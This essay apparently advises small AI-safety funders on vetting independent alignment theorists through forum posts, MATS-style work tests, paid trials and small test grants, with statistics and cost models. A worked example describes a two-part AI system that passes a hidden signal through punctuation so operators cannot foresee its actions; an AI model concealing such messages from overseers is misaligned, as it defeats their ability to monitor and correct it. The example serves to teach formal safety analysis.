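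The main advantage of this filter is that a staff member who couldn't have found the flaw may still be able to follow the exchange. They can still misjudge it, since a confident critic can be wrong and an applicant can sound stubborn because he is right. If the fund can't tell who won an important argument, it should ask someone who can. It should also look at what else the critic has written, since a comment may come from a friend of the applicant, another newcomer or a chatbot.

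| What happened | What the fund can conclude |
|---|---|
| A commenter found a specific flaw and the author repaired it or narrowed the claim | The author can improve the theory, so a full review is probably worthwhile |
| A commenter found a specific flaw and the author avoided it | The fund should ask about it once, and decline if he avoids it again |
| A commenter showed that the idea already exists under another name | The fund should ask what the new version adds |
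| Several people said they couldn't follow the post | The writing failed, and the theory remains untested |
| People praised or mocked the post without discussing the argument | Almost nothing |

The fund should also allow enough time for replies, because a slow reply may be due to posting limits rather than evasion. In 2023, LessWrong limited new users to three comments a day and one post a week, so a newcomer facing six critics might need several days to answer them all.

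### What votes measure

A fund can read a post's vote total in a second, but a few votes contain little information even under favourable conditions. LessWrong calls this total "karma", and an established user's vote can count for several points. Suppose instead that all votes have equal weight, that voters vote independently, and that 70% of them would upvote a sound theory but only 50% would upvote an empty one. With three votes per post, the number of upvotes separates sound theories from empty ones with an AUC of 0.69, counting ties as half. With eight votes, the AUC rises to 0.79.

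Real voters can see the current total, and two experiments suggest that seeing it influences people's choices, though neither involved research proposals. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a social news site where users vote on each other's comments. They randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments a single upvote or downvote as soon as the comments appeared. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other users tended to correct them. The size of the effect varied by topic.

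Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how seeing other people's choices affects which songs become popular. More than 14,000 people took part on a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others were split into eight groups and could also see how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. The results varied widely between groups, although the same songs should have succeeded in every group if popularity depended only on quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one group and 40th in another. When the researchers also sorted the songs by popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

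LessWrong also gives more prominence to posts with more karma, so a few early votes can determine how many people see a post. Unlike musical taste, a theorem has a right answer, so a forum full of people who check proofs might correct a bad start, but only if several of them read the proof. If the post links to forty pages of theory, many voters will instead vote on the summary, the tone or the author's name.

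Some votes reflect moderation policy rather than readers' opinions. In the spring of 2023, before the list of rejected posts existed, the moderators planned to strongly downvote posts that didn't meet their quality bar. High scores can also mislead. In 2026, a moderator reported seeing clearly machine-written posts that had reached around 20 karma.

Early votes on LessWrong could be tested against later judgement by comparing posts' karma from their first week with their scores in the site's annual review. Each December, users vote again on posts from the previous year, after they have had at least eleven months to see which ideas proved useful. Range restriction would be a problem, because a post that everyone overlooked is unlikely to reach the final vote. The same community also votes both times, and it may still have the same blind spots. A better test would have qualified people review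 a random sample of low-scoring theory posts without seeing the scores.

Until someone has done that, a fund shouldn't set a minimum score. It can use a high score as a hint that the comments are worth reading.

### Researchers who wrote in public first

In 2019, a reader of LTFF's grant announcements noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers it had recently funded had little or no online presence. He knew of only two exceptions. He would have been most excited to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and he named five, including John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes.

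Wentworth and Byrnes both later did alignment research full-time with grant money. LTFF funded Wentworth's mathematical work on abstraction, and he went on to judge the AI Alignment Awards. Byrnes, a physicist who had been writing about alignment in his spare time, got his first full-time funding with help from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. In both cases, a careful reader of a public forum identified someone promising before he had conventional credentials in the field.

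But two successes are weak evidence that the filter is accurate. Nobody counted the people who wrote equally interesting posts in 2019 and achieved nothing afterwards. Wentworth and Byrnes also wrote many posts over a long period, so readers could see how they responded to criticism. A fund that asks for one post learns much less about the applicant.

One of the fund's managers said that LTFF had received relatively few applications from people who were active online, and he was usually excited when one applied. Another manager had found some of the fund's grantees through networking. Someone else in the discussion thought that most alignment researchers rarely posted on the forums, and that people at private research retreats were stronger on average than those who wrote online. If he was right, a strict requirement for a public record would have excluded many of the better applicants.

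Another of the five people on the reader's list replied that LTFF had rejected their earlier, low-effort application, which had no public posts or references because they hardly knew anyone in the research community. They suspected that isolated people post online because they have no colleagues to ask for feedback. For applicants like this one and the engineer, a public discussion can partly replace the references that a better-connected applicant would provide. This is a good reason to offer a public write-up as an option, but not to require one from everyone.

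### When nobody replies

The engineer's post will most likely get no response. One user counted 507 posts published on LessWrong in February 2026. The engineer's post competes with the rest for the attention of the few people who enjoy reading alignment theory, and it takes longer to understand than most.

A lack of serious comments may be only weak evidence against a theory. Suppose a fund asks the 43 applicants who passed the first filter to publish a post, and 4 of them have worthwhile theories. Suppose also that 30% of the worthwhile theories and 20% of the weak ones attract a serious comment. About 34 posts then get no serious comment, and on average 2.8 of them are worthwhile. Getting no serious comment lowers the chance that a theory is worthwhile only from 9% to 8%. If the fund declined every applicant who got no serious comment, it would lose 70% of the worthwhile theories.

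These rates are invented, and silence would mean more on a forum where good theories almost always got a reply. But people ignore posts for many reasons unrelated to quality. One newcomer to LessWrong complained that his essays on AI and competition got silence, then downvotes. A sympathetic user thought the essays looked coherent and were probably correct, but he hadn't read them either, because he expected to agree with them and saw no reason to spend the time.

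The response depends heavily on how the post is written. A post with a clear opening, familiar terms and links to earlier LessWrong discussions is more likely to get past the moderators and find readers. This can give someone who has spent years on the forum and has a mediocre idea an advantage over a thoughtful outsider. The fund can reduce this advantage by commenting on the summary before the applicant publishes it, or by giving him an hour with someone who knows the forum's vocabulary. That person could tell the engineer, for example, that alignment researchers already study hidden messages in a model's text under the name "steganography".

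The 2025 guide for people with a chatbot-assisted theory advises those who get no feedback to make the post shorter, clearer and simpler, and to try again. It also recommends running an experiment first, but exempts pure mathematics, so the engineer would still need someone to check his proofs. Its most useful suggestion for him may be to submit the theory to a language model he hasn't discussed it with, without revealing that it is his. He can do that before publishing.

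### Work that shouldn't be public

Some applicants have good reasons not to publish. A theory about how AI systems might deceive their operators could help someone build a system that does so, and a better understanding of how a model learns could speed up the development of more powerful ones. MIRI had announced by 2019 that it would keep its research private by default. Other applicants may have an employer who restricts what they can publish, or fear that someone will take their idea.

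One commenter on the 2025 guide wrote to experts privately and heard nothing. He didn't want to post his ideas publicly in case they were good. He decided instead to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it. A fund that strictly required a public post would reject him because of his caution.

Publication can also hurt applicants whose ideas are bad. LessWrong's list of rejected posts is public, so an unsuccessful applicant may leave a permanent record of their mistake under their own name. The risk is more serious for someone who is unwell and whose theory grew out of a delusion. The fund should let people use a pseudonym, and it shouldn't push anyone who seems to be in distress to publish.

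Applicants who can't publish could send the same 1,500 words to two readers who agree to keep them confidential. The fund would lose the chance that a stranger finds a flaw, but it would know that someone had read the theory. The fund should ask for a brief explanation of why publishing would be harmful, since otherwise people with weak theories could choose the private route to avoid criticism.

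### Paying for one good comment

If nobody has written a serious comment after two weeks, the simplest solution is for the fund to pay one informed critic for three hours to read the post, check the most important step in the manuscript and write a public comment. At $100 an hour, this would cost $300 per post, or about $10,200 for the 34 posts in the example that received no serious comment. Full reviews of the same 34 applications, at eight hours each, would cost about $27,200.

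The fund can spend less by paying only when the summary makes a checkable claim. It could also ask the applicant to name the step they are least sure of, so that the critic doesn't have to search forty pages for it.

A paid critic gives the engineer something specific to answer, and other readers may join in once a discussion has started. But individual reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, so the fund should treat one critic's comment as a question for the engineer, not as a score. If his answer is good but the critic remains unimpressed, a second person should read the exchange before the fund declines the application.

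The critic's comment could also discourage other readers if it opens with a harsh verdict, just as early votes influence later ones. The critic would do better to start with the strongest specific problem and leave any overall opinion for a private note to the fund. The critic should also say publicly that the fund is paying, and shouldn't vote on the post.

This filter takes more of the applicants' time than the fund's. If each of the 43 spends twenty hours on background reading, writing and replies, they spend 860 hours in total. Requiring a post from all 200 applicants at the start would also give forum moderators up to 200 extra posts to sort. A fund that runs this kind of program should talk to the moderators before the first round, and might offer to pay for some of their time.

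## Work tests and paid trial periods

The fund learns from a public post how the engineer defends a theory he may have spent ten years building, but much less about what he would do with the next twelve months. To find out, the fund can give him some new research to do and look at the result.

A work test takes hours, so a fund can send one to dozens of people and mark each fairly quickly. A paid trial takes weeks or months and costs thousands of dollars per person, but it can show things a single task can't, such as whether someone drops a bad idea after three days or defends it for a month.

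### Neel Nanda's selection process

Neel Nanda uses a work test followed by a trial to choose the fellows for his MATS stream. He leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside trained models, a field called mechanistic interpretability. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists an application deadline of 23 December 2025 and a five-week online phase for about 32 people from 2 February to 6 March. About 8 of them would continue to a 12-week in-person research phase from 1 June to 21 August.

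The previous round, which closed in August 2025, had the same numbers and worked like this:

1. Applicants chose an interpretability problem and spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on it. They could spend two more hours on a summary.
2. Nanda looked for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and good judgement about what to try. His ideal application taught him something new.
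3. About 32 people joined the paid online phase. They spent three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs.
4. Nanda chose about 8 people, largely on the strength of their sprint projects. They then worked in pairs on a paper and met him for an hour and a half each week.

He allowed, and even recommended, using language models because he wanted to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would actually have. But he rejected write-ups that read like unedited chatbot text. By contrast, MATS's general rule for summer 2026 banned language models from every part of an application unless a particular test allowed them.

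The process lets in people from outside the subfield. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little interpretability before. Over four cohorts he took seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a neuroscientist, among others, although the largest group was PhD students and recent graduates in machine learning. Nearly all his recent fellows have published a conference paper as joint first author, so the people he picks do well under his supervision. But nobody knows whether the people he turned away would have done worse, and Nanda calls his assessments very noisy.

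The process takes a lot of time, but little of it is Nanda's. Suppose 200 people apply and each spends 14 hours on the task and summary. Suppose also that Nanda spends 15 minutes reading each write-up and an hour reading each sprint project, and that a part-time week is 15 hours.

| Stage | Applicants' time | Nanda's time |
|---|---|---|
| Work test, 200 people | 2,800 hours, unpaid | 50 hours |
| Three part-time weeks, 32 people | 1,440 hours, paid | Not counted |
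| Two-week sprint, 16 pairs | 2,560 hours, paid | 16 hours |
| Total | 6,800 hours | 66 hours |

For each of the 8 places, applicants spend 850 hours and Nanda spends about 8. MATS pays a $19,200 stipend for its 12-week winter 2027 program, or $40 an hour for full-time work. At that rate, the 4,000 paid hours would cost $160,000. A small fund with a million-dollar budget could copy the 12-hour task but not the five-week phase.

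### The people Nanda doesn't choose

About 24 people leave after the sprint. In the summer 2025 round, five of those who didn't continue found another MATS mentor, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. If that round was the usual size, at least nine people left with neither a mentor nor a paper. They may still have learned something, since the median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These figures come from the invitation to apply written by Nanda, who had good reason to present the phase favourably.

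Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now mentors his own stream, offers a second way in by interviewing people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*). In summer 2026, those people also had time to make other plans, because decisions came in mid-March and the research phase began in June.

Much less is known about the people who did the 12-hour task and went no further. Nanda reports that some enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research, but nobody seems to have tracked what the group did afterwards. He tried to design the task to be worth doing even for people he rejects. A fund that copies it should do the same, for example by letting applicants publish what they write.

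An applicant is easier to judge from a solo trial than from work done in a pair. If one partner has the idea and the other does most of the experiments, it is hard to tell from the project who would do well alone. A good researcher can also lose a place because of a weak partner.

### What MATS's tests predicted

Nanda hasn't published scores, but the unsigned MATS analysis described earlier covers several other tests. Many empirical streams tested applicants' research judgement, or "taste", by asking them to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that, among 393 takers, the test predicted which applicants streams would rank, with an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69). The composite score that language models had assigned to the same people's written applications did about as well, with an AUC of 0.62.

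| Result on the taste test | Takers | Ranked by a stream | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 46 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 35 |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% | 64 |

A program that kept only people who met or exceeded expectations would have kept 75 of the 100 unflagged people whom streams ranked and 57% of the others. Keeping only the top group would have removed nearly nine in ten of the others, but also about three-quarters of the people whom streams ranked. The test is therefore better at removing the weakest applicants than at finding the strongest.

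The 24 people whom MATS flagged for AI misuse scored as high on average as the top group, so they would have looked like some of the best candidates on scores alone. Streams apparently saw both the flags and the scores. The flags probably explain why streams ranked only three of the 24. Seeing the scores may have made streams more likely to rank applicants who scored well, which would inflate the AUC.

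The test is useful mainly because it measures something the written application doesn't. Its correlation with the composite was 0.03, so the two probably make different mistakes. Under the normal model used earlier, two independent scores with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62 should reach about 0.68 together. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* measured 0.67. The improvement over the composite alone was 0.045, with a confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.095, so it could be due to chance. The first half of the test did as well as the whole, which suggests that a fund could use a shorter one.

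A writing test for policy applicants did worse. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports an average of 3.2 for both the 16 applicants whom streams ranked and the 66 whom they didn't, though its text describes the ranked applicants' scores as "visibly higher". The sample is small, but the result is discouraging because a written argument is closer to alignment theory than code is.

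### Why a coding test can look useless

MATS has also used a coding test from CodeSignal, which sells standard programming assessments. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the scores predicted admission in three earlier cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among the people MATS admitted, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort).

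The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Reviewers had the coding scores when they chose whom to admit, so it isn't surprising that the scores predicted admission. The later correlations are also lower because of range restriction and because reviewers trade one strength against another. Applicants admitted despite poor code usually have stronger research records than those admitted for their programming.

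An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose coding ability and research record are unrelated among applicants, and each correlates at 0.30 with later performance. A program adds the two scores and admits the top 10%. Among those it admits, the correlation between coding ability and performance falls to about 0.07. With 70 fellows, MATS couldn't have distinguished a correlation that small from zero. MATS's real selection was less mechanical, so the drop may have been smaller.

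The mentors' ratings are also a crude outcome measure. Mentors were supposed to rate four separate qualities, but MATS found that a single overall impression explains 60–70% of the variation in their ratings.

In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 people because of their coding scores alone, and streams ranked 5 of them. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* calls this clearly worthwhile, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. But those low scorers had an average composite of 0.06 on a scale that runs to 4, so they were not typical borderline applicants. The people advanced for their coding scores averaged 2.55, slightly above the final-stage average. Streams ranked 19% of all final-stage applicants, so 5 out of 14 (36%) is promising, but the confidence interval runs from 16% to 61%.

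The engineering test mentioned earlier, which 87 people took, was a five-hour take-home task for a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.15 between scores on this task and scores on the coding test, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a group that size. Six of the 87 received offers from these mentors, so applicants spent a combined 73 hours or so on the test for each offer. Other streams ranked some of the applicants who didn't get an offer.

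### Nanda's trainees and the composite

Streams ranked 8 (57%) of the 14 Nanda trainees whom the composite rejected and 5 (56%) of the 9 who passed.

The 9 people who passed the composite score, which was based on written applications, did no better on the 12-hour task than the 14 who were rejected. This suggests that the score didn't measure what matters in a research sprint, and that such a task can find able people whom the score misses.

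The comparison is partly circular, though. Most of the 8 were ranked through Nanda's separate process, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* He had chosen these people with his own work test, watched them in the sprint and then decided whom to rank. If he values something that other mentors don't, he would have favoured it at both steps. The sprint did give him two weeks of new evidence, so his later judgement isn't just a repeat of the first. In a fairer test, mentors who know neither score would rate the sprint projects. The test would also include some people whom Nanda rejected after the 12-hour task, since these numbers don't cover them.

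### What hiring research found

Psychologists have studied work tests in ordinary hiring for decades. They measure a selection method's validity as the correlation between its scores and later job performance, usually rated by a supervisor. A widely cited 1998 summary ranked work samples first, with a validity of 0.54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that researchers had overcorrected for range restriction and that most of these estimates were too high.

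The problem came from studies of current employees. Researchers had used studies of job applicants to work out how much selection narrows the range of scores, then applied the same large correction to employees hired by some other method. Those employees' scores usually cover almost the full range, so the correction should have been small or zero.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates and how much they vary between settings. The last column below gives the share of the best 2.5% of applicants that a fund would keep if it passed the top 20% by score. It is calculated with the normal model used earlier for full reviews, with the new estimates as correlations.

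| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | About 90% of settings exceed | Best applicants kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 54% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 47% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 45% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 34% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 25% |

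A random draw would keep 20%. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed guide. The estimates for mental ability are the most contested. Later work lowered the figure further, to 0.23. Critics of the revision think the figure should be higher and object that the analysis ignored how complex the jobs were.

An ordinary conversation with an applicant adds much less than most interviewers probably think. Yet many MATS mentors seem to have relied on such conversations in 2024. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one applicant's interviews with up to twelve mentors, mostly 15 to 30 minutes long. Some mentors brainstormed research ideas, and others asked nothing and just offered to answer the applicant's questions. A fund that holds a call after a work test could improve the call at no cost by asking every applicant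 the same few questions about their work and scoring each answer before asking the next question.

These results come from ordinary jobs, so they apply to alignment research only by analogy. Sackett and colleagues also warn that work samples suit people who already have the job's skills, and generally don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn those skills after starting. The engineer has never done conventional alignment research. If he scored badly on an interpretability task, the fund would learn that he doesn't know interpretability, which it could have guessed from his application.

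### What carries over to theory

A 12-hour test works for Nanda partly because an interpretability experiment can give an answer within an afternoon. An applicant can try an idea, see it fail and try another, and Nanda can check from the plots whether the conclusion follows. A theorist might spend the same 12 hours looking for the right definition and produce only a few bad ones. Those failures may be good work, but a reader can't easily tell them from aimless work.

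MATS hasn't introduced a standard test specifically for theorists. In its winter 2027 process, all applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical applicants then take tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Theory applicants skip these later tests and apply directly to streams, where each mentor can set their own questions.

For Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, MATS describes a fellow's fit as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophical skill might struggle to see which theorems are interesting, while a good philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or check proofs. A test of proofs alone would miss philosophical skill, so the fund needs a task in which the applicant has to choose what to prove and notice when a correct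 proof doesn't address the original problem.

### A two-week trial for a conceptual proposal

A trial task could have three parts: the applicant formalises one claim, finds the simplest counterexample to it, and revises the claim. The fund pays for 80 hours of work, done either full-time over two weeks or part-time over a month or two.

1. Before the trial starts, the applicant and a qualified reader spend an hour choosing one claim that the proposal depends on.
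2. In the first four days, the applicant writes one page that defines every term and states the claim with all its assumptions.
3. In the next three days, he looks for the smallest case where the definitions apply but the claim fails, or where the claim holds but is useless. He then discusses it with the reader for half an hour.
4. In the last three days, he repairs the claim and writes three pages on what he tried, what changed and what he can no longer promise.
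5. Two readers score the result separately and then hold a short call with him.

The engineer would probably choose his claim that a closed system can't deceive its operators about what it will do. In his two-part design, the reporting part has a hidden state *s*, which includes any plan it has, and writes a report *r* = *R*(*s*). The other part takes an action *a* = *A*(*r*). The hidden state affects the action only through the report, so the system is closed by his definition.

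The simplest counterexample has two states and two reports. In the first state, the system writes "The pump is fine." and in the second it writes "The pump is fine!" The acting part leaves the pump running if the report ends with a full stop and shuts it off if the report ends with an exclamation mark. Everything that affects the action is in the report, yet the operators read the same message both times and can't tell what will happen.

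To repair the claim, he writes *m*(*r*) for what the operators understand from a report *r*, and requires that *A*(*r*) = *A*(*r*′) whenever *m*(*r*) = *m*(*r*′). Two reports that mean the same thing to the operators then always lead to the same action. Anyone who knows the rule can now predict the action from what the operators understood, and the exclamation mark no longer works as a secret signal.

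A good applicant would also notice that the new theorem guarantees predictable actions but not the honest reports the engineer wanted. If the pump is falsely reported to be overheating, the acting part shuts it off, as the operators expect, but they wrongly believe it was overheating. The theorem also requires someone to know what the operators would understand from every possible report, which could be as hard as the original problem.

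The readers could give up to three points for each of four things:

- A person who hasn't read the manuscript can apply the definitions to a new example.
- The counterexample is correct, and nothing in it is unnecessary.
- The revision blocks the counterexample for a reason, without simply declaring such cases illegal.
- The applicant states what the revised claim no longer promises.

An applicant should not lose points for finding that his original claim is false. If applicants think they have to defend the claim to get the grant, they will choose one too vague to disprove.

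The fund should let him use a language model, because he would use one during the grant and a ban would be hard to enforce at home. A chatbot could probably produce the pump example in seconds, so the algebra is less informative than his choice of claim and his account of what the theorem lost. The readers can also ask for dated notes, including dead ends, and change one assumption during the call.

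### Cost and limits of the trial

At MATS's rate of $1,600 a week, the fund would pay the engineer $3,200. It would also need six and a half hours of expert time (the opening hour, the half-hour discussion, and two and a half hours from each of the two readers), which adds $650 at $100 an hour. The total of $3,850 is about 6% of the $60,000 he wants.

A full review of his manuscript would take thirty expert hours and cost about $3,000, so the trial is slightly more expensive but takes less than a quarter of the experts' time. An average application takes eight hours to review, so a trial would cost almost five times as much as a full review and save only an hour and a half. Two-week trials therefore make sense mainly for unusually long manuscripts, or when a full review has ended in disagreement. For the other applicants, the fund could use only the first part of the trial, as a four-hour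 work test. If it offered this test to all 43 people who passed the first filter in the invented round, it would pay them $6,880 in total, and reading their answers would take about 22 hours, at half an hour each.

No published study appears to have tested a trial like this. Before relying on it, the fund could pay four or five theorists whose work it already respects to do the same task on an unfamiliar claim. If they score badly, the task or the scoring needs to change.

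Even a good trial wouldn't settle the most important question, which is whether the engineer's research would be useful. He might produce a clean definition, a neat counterexample and a true theorem about systems that no company will ever build. He could repair a claim in two weeks, but that is usually too little time to find a new direction, which is what he would spend most of the year doing. The trial's regular deadlines and a reader's attention may also bring out work that he wouldn't produce alone.

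The trial could also reject some worthwhile theories. Some ideas are still too vague to formalise, and an applicant who has to formalise one after four days may produce a precise statement of the wrong idea. An applicant who proposes a new way of looking at a problem might do better to spend the second week applying it to two examples the reader chose and explaining what it predicts in each.

### Six-month stipends as trials

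LTFF used much longer trials. According to one of its guest managers, the fund was often keen to pay people to try alignment research for about six months, and could keep funding them if they did well. It normally paid about 70% of what they could earn in industry, mainly to discourage people who only wanted the money. For someone who could earn $150,000 a year, that comes to $52,500 for six months, or as much as sixteen two-week trials.

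Six months gives a theorist time to replace a bad definition with a better one. But nobody supervises the work, so the fund often learns whether this happened only from the final report and the request for more money. MATS's main program is a better-supervised trial of about three months, in which each fellow meets a mentor every week. But it isn't very selective at the end. MATS reports that about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one, while a quarter of Nanda's trainees continue after the sprint. These rates don't show which program makes better decisions, because MATS's fellows have already passed a much harder selection.

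A discount on salary works as a costly signal only if the applicant has a salary to give up. LTFF's managers set the rate case by case. They were unlikely to pay 70% of a $300,000 salary, but someone who could earn only $50,000 might get all of it or more. The engineer is retired, so a discount formula would pay him nothing or require a guess at his salary. A flat hourly rate for every trial avoids this problem and doesn't reward people for having had a well-paid job.

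### Pay and who can take part

The fund should promptly pay everyone who finishes a trial in good faith, whatever the result. Otherwise the trial favors people who can afford two weeks without income. A fund that doesn't pay for applicants' time might also set a 20-hour task carelessly. Nanda's 12-hour test is unpaid. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes 31 unpaid hours of forms, tests and interviews, though the applicant had unusually many interviews. A small fund should probably pay for tests longer than about four hours, but for a test of an hour or two, the paperwork might be more trouble than the payment is worth.

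Money doesn't help people who have no free time, so the fund should let them spread out the 80 hours. Some employment contracts forbid outside work, and some visas forbid paid work or limit its hours. Applicants with these restrictions may need a prize, an unpaid option or a later start, and the fund should check the rules before it promises anything. For its summer 2026 program, MATS couldn't accept part-time participants in the US who needed a J-1 exchange visa, but it could let them take part remotely or from the UK.

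Time zones can also exclude people. Most of Nanda's online sessions were between 5 and 8 p.m. UK time, which is 1 to 4 a.m. in Beijing in winter. He made them optional, but anyone in Asia had fewer chances to meet potential partners. For a theory trial, the fund can hold the midpoint discussion in writing and schedule the two calls at a time that suits the applicant.

Paying people doesn't make the test itself fair either. In the American hiring data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, the average gap between White and Black people's scores was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. The same gaps may not appear in a test of alignment theory, but a fund shouldn't assume that a practical task is neutral. It can at least hide names and backgrounds from the readers until they have scored the written work, and give every applicant an example of a good answer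 before the test starts.

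## Tiny test grants

A test grant tests the project more than the applicant, unlike a paid trial, which requires qualified readers to look closely at how the applicant works. The fund gives the engineer a small sum to answer one question about his theory, leaves him alone until an agreed date, and then uses the answer to decide whether to pay for the rest of the project.

### What to agree before paying

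The fund and the applicant should settle four things in writing:

1. the sum
2. one question that the money should answer, and whose answer neither of them knows yet
3. the date when the fund will look at the result
4. the decision rule, meaning which results lead to a larger grant, which results end the matter, and who decides in between

Suppose the engineer has repaired his theorem as described earlier, so that it now assumes someone knows what the operators would understand from every possible report. He could meet that condition by limiting the system's reports to fifty fixed sentences with agreed meanings. But a system that can report so little may be too clumsy to control anything, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it is. The fund could pay him $2,000 to test this on a simulated pumping station, which a control engineer should be able to build in a month.

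The fund writes ten faults, such as a blocked valve, and keeps them secret until the month is over. If the restricted system handles at least eight of them as well as an unrestricted one does, the fund makes the larger grant. If it handles four or fewer that well, the fund declines. If it handles five to seven, a named staff member decides within two weeks. A pass wouldn't prove that fifty sentences are enough for a more capable system, but a clear failure would rule out his simplest repair.

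GiveWell, which recommends grants mostly in global health, once made a similar test grant. An early education program run by Save the Children had shown promising short-term effects, and GiveWell wanted to know whether the children were better off years later. Before paying for a long-term study, it funded a research organisation called 3ie to check whether the children could still be found. GiveWell believed the study needed a follow-up rate of over 80% to be reliable. If 3ie reached that rate, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy could choose to fund the full study for another $2.1 million. The result was unusually easy to judge because it only required counting the children 3ie had found.

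### When testing beats funding outright

The fund can pay for a whole project now, or it can pay for a test and then fund the project only if it passes. Six numbers determine which is better:

- *p* is the chance that the project is worthwhile.
- *V* is the value of a worthwhile project to the fund, in dollars. A weak project is worth nothing.
- *F* is the cost of the full grant.
- *c* is the whole cost of the test, including staff time.
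- *s* is the chance that a worthwhile project passes the test, which is the test's sensitivity.
- *f* is the chance that a weak project passes, which is one minus the test's specificity.

If the fund pays outright, it spends *F* in every case and gains *V* with probability *p*. Its expected gain is:

*p*·*V* − *F*

If the fund tests first, it always spends *c*. With probability *p*·*s*, the project is worthwhile and passes, and the fund gains *V* − *F*. With probability (1 − *p*)·*f*, the project is weak but passes anyway, and the fund loses *F*. The expected gain is:

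−*c* + *p*·*s*·(*V* − *F*) − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F*

Suppose a project costs $80,000 and has a 3% chance of being worth $2 million. A $5,000 test passes 60% of worthwhile projects and 10% of weak ones. Funding the project without testing it loses $20,000 on average, because 3% of $2 million is only $60,000. Testing first gains about $22,000 on average, which is $34,560 from worthwhile projects that pass, minus $7,760 lost on weak ones that pass and $5,000 for the test.

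Out of every 100 such projects, about 2 worthwhile ones and 10 weak ones pass, so the fund has to accept that about five out of six of its larger grants will fail.

The answer also depends on how promising the project looked at the start:

| Chance that the project is worthwhile | Funding outright | Testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$60,000 | −$1,400 |
| 3% | −$20,000 | $21,800 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $45,000 |
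| 10% | $120,000 | $103,000 |

With these numbers, testing is the best choice when the chance is between about 1% and 8%. Below that range, the fund should decline without a test. Above it, the test does more harm than good because it rejects 40% of worthwhile projects to save $80,000 on each weak one.

That upper limit assumes that the fund can afford every project with a positive expected gain, which a small fund usually can't. If it has a long queue of applicants who each have a 10% chance, testing first yields about $7 of value per dollar spent, while funding outright yields $2.50.

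All of this depends on the test passing worthwhile projects more often than weak ones. If it passes both equally often, *s* equals *f* and the formula becomes −*c* + *s*·(*p*·*V* − *F*). In the example, the fund would lose the $5,000 and also make some bad $80,000 grants at random. If the test passes 10% of weak projects, it has to pass at least 22% of worthwhile ones for the fund to break even. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for a test grant in alignment theory.

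The value of success, *V*, is just as uncertain. In the example, testing costs more than it returns if a worthwhile project is worth less than about $790,000, and a funder can easily misjudge the value of a theory by more than that. Before it starts, a fund should at least check whether its decision would change if *V* were half as large.

### Who makes small first grants

Every application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also requests a Speculation Grant, and receiving one guarantees a place in the main round. SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million through that round in 2026. People called speculators approve these grants throughout the year, and can do so for the current round until two weeks after its deadline. An organisation usually gets the money within a month of approval, while the main round takes six to eight months.

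Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applications without one rarely reach evaluation, so this figure doesn't measure how often speculators approve requests.

A Speculation Grant differs from a test grant in that a speculator's approval is enough to let an applicant into the round, before anyone knows how the money was spent. Approval therefore mainly shows that one informed person was willing to back the project. This filter is fast and takes little effort, but it doesn't help much with a theory that no speculator understands. The engineer would also need to set up a company or find a charity to host him, since SFF doesn't accept applications from private individuals.

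Manifund's regrantors can make small grants without a committee. Their grants averaged about $15,000 and went to 201 projects, some of which received more than one. Repeat grants aren't necessarily decisions to extend earlier funding, because two regrantors may have split the cost. Lyptus Research, for example, received $50,000 and $100,000 in bridge funding in the same month.

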